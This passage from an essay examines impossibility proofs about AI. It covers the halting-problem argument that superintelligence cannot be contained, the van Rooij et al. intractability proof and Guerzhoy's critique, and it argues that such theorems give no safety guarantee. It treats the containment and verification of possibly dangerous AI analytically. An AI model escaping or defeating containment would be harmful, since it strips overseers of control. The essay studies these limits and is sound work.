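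This guarantee requires the true hypothesis to stay in the set. To make that at least 99% likely, the theorem sets the threshold for "plausible" below a hundredth of the true hypothesis's starting weight. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe, the threshold is about 10^−303. A threshold that low could admit an enormous number of hypotheses, and the agent might need help very often at first, although the probability of asking eventually falls to zero. Nobody has a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to endorse using such a group where a catastrophe is possible, because it might not cover every relevant hypothesis.

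### Programs that no checker can classify

A single exception is enough to break a guarantee, and many impossibility proofs provide only that. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) starts from the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

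Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether a program would harm people. For any program, someone could write a second one that runs the first in isolation and does something harmful once the first stops. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, which they assume can run any program.

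Even a short program can be hard to classify as safe or harmful. It might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and do harm if it finds one. To classify it, a checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that no such number exists. But nobody has to run this program. A cautious checker could answer "safe", "harmful" or "don't know", and its users could run only the programs it labels "safe". They would have to give up some harmless programs, but the checker could still be right every time it answers "safe", despite the halting problem. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that, despite undecidability, an algorithm can answer the halting question for some inputs.

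Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification, which proves properties of programs, works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would have the state of the world as its input. This is a serious practical objection, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. An operating system can run any program, yet engineers have proved that some operating systems keep programs from reading one another's memory. Harm is much harder to define than access to memory, and a network with billions of parameters is much harder to analyze than an operating system. For these reasons, a safety guarantee for such a network may well be out of reach, even though checking one particular network is not the problem Turing proved unsolvable.

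Their own example, the "busy beaver", has since shown that particular cases of an undecidable problem can be solved. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before stopping. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016 nobody could identify them even among machines with five states, because about 40 of those machines had not been shown to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, produced a computer-checked proof that settled which five-state machines stop.

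Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but acknowledge that computability theory can't settle that question.

### Learning to act like a person

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer an impossibility proof about capability. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program of limited size that picks a humanlike behavior slightly more often than chance would, and the search only has to succeed with some small probability. van Rooij and colleagues conclude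 that even this is intractable, meaning that the time required grows too fast with the size of the situations. Doubling the size from 100 to 200 bits multiplies n³ by only 8, but it multiplies 2^n by about 10^30.

The proof uses a problem already known to have no fast solution under standard assumptions. The input is a set of random examples, each a string of bits with a one-bit label. Either some short, efficient program predicts the label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to find out which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A score clearly above chance would mean that the perfect program exists. This would solve the problem quickly, so under the same assumptions Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

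Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on data about people, but the proof covers any data that a fast program can generate, and a method that fails on some of that data could still succeed on data about people. Applied to the labeled photographs of ImageNet, a standard test for image recognition, instead of human behavior, the same proof would make learning to classify them intractable, yet neural networks learned to do so years ago. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

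How much examples reveal about unseen situations depends on the structure of the data. Suppose each situation is a string of 20 bits and the behavior is a single bit. If every possible rule is equally likely, observing the behavior in 1,000 of the roughly one million situations gives no information about the rest. But if the behavior always copies one of the 20 bits, ten random examples will usually identify which one. Each wrong bit has a 1/1,024 chance of matching the behavior in all ten examples, so on average only about 0.02 wrong candidates remain.

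van Rooij and colleagues maintain that the real task must be even harder than Dr. Ingenia's, because real data are incomplete and noisy. As Guerzhoy points out, they made the task easier in those respects but harder in another, by requiring success on data that may have nothing to do with people. One could try to repair the proof by showing that human behavior includes unlearnable patterns, such as the output of a secret code. The repair would also have to show that those patterns matter to what people want from AI. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behavior is learnable.

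*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from natural history. If no physical process could tractably produce beings with human-level language, then their appearance on Earth would have been exponentially unlikely, unless the standard assumptions about intractability are wrong. This is a good challenge to the view that nothing could tractably produce such beings. It is weaker against the claim about Dr. Ingenia, because evolution did not learn from a record of human behavior.

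By late 2026, AI systems that learned largely from human data were proving theorems that mathematicians had sought for years and, in METR's tests, completing many software tasks that take people hours. These successes don't strictly refute a theorem about how difficulty grows, since each involves situations of some finite size. But the theorem doesn't specify a size at which success must stop, so it can't support the prediction by van Rooij and colleagues that AI systems of the next few decades will be mere "decoys". The theorem's standard for success is also very low if taken literally. If a behavior is the next word, chosen from 50,000, then chance is one in 50,000, and language models do far better than that on human text.

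If P equaled NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) observes that AI and other advances already provide most of the practical benefits this would bring, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. Cryptographers deliberately choose problems whose typical cases are hard, and nobody has shown that typical cases of human behavior are hard in this way.

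van Rooij and colleagues anticipated that AI would look impressive, and argued that rigorous tests would show it to be quite unlike people. That may be true of many systems, but a system can prove a theorem or break into a computer network without going about it as a person would. Someone who cites the theorem as a reason not to prepare for powerful AI is treating it as a safety guarantee, and one learnable route to dangerous abilities would be enough to make that guarantee fail.
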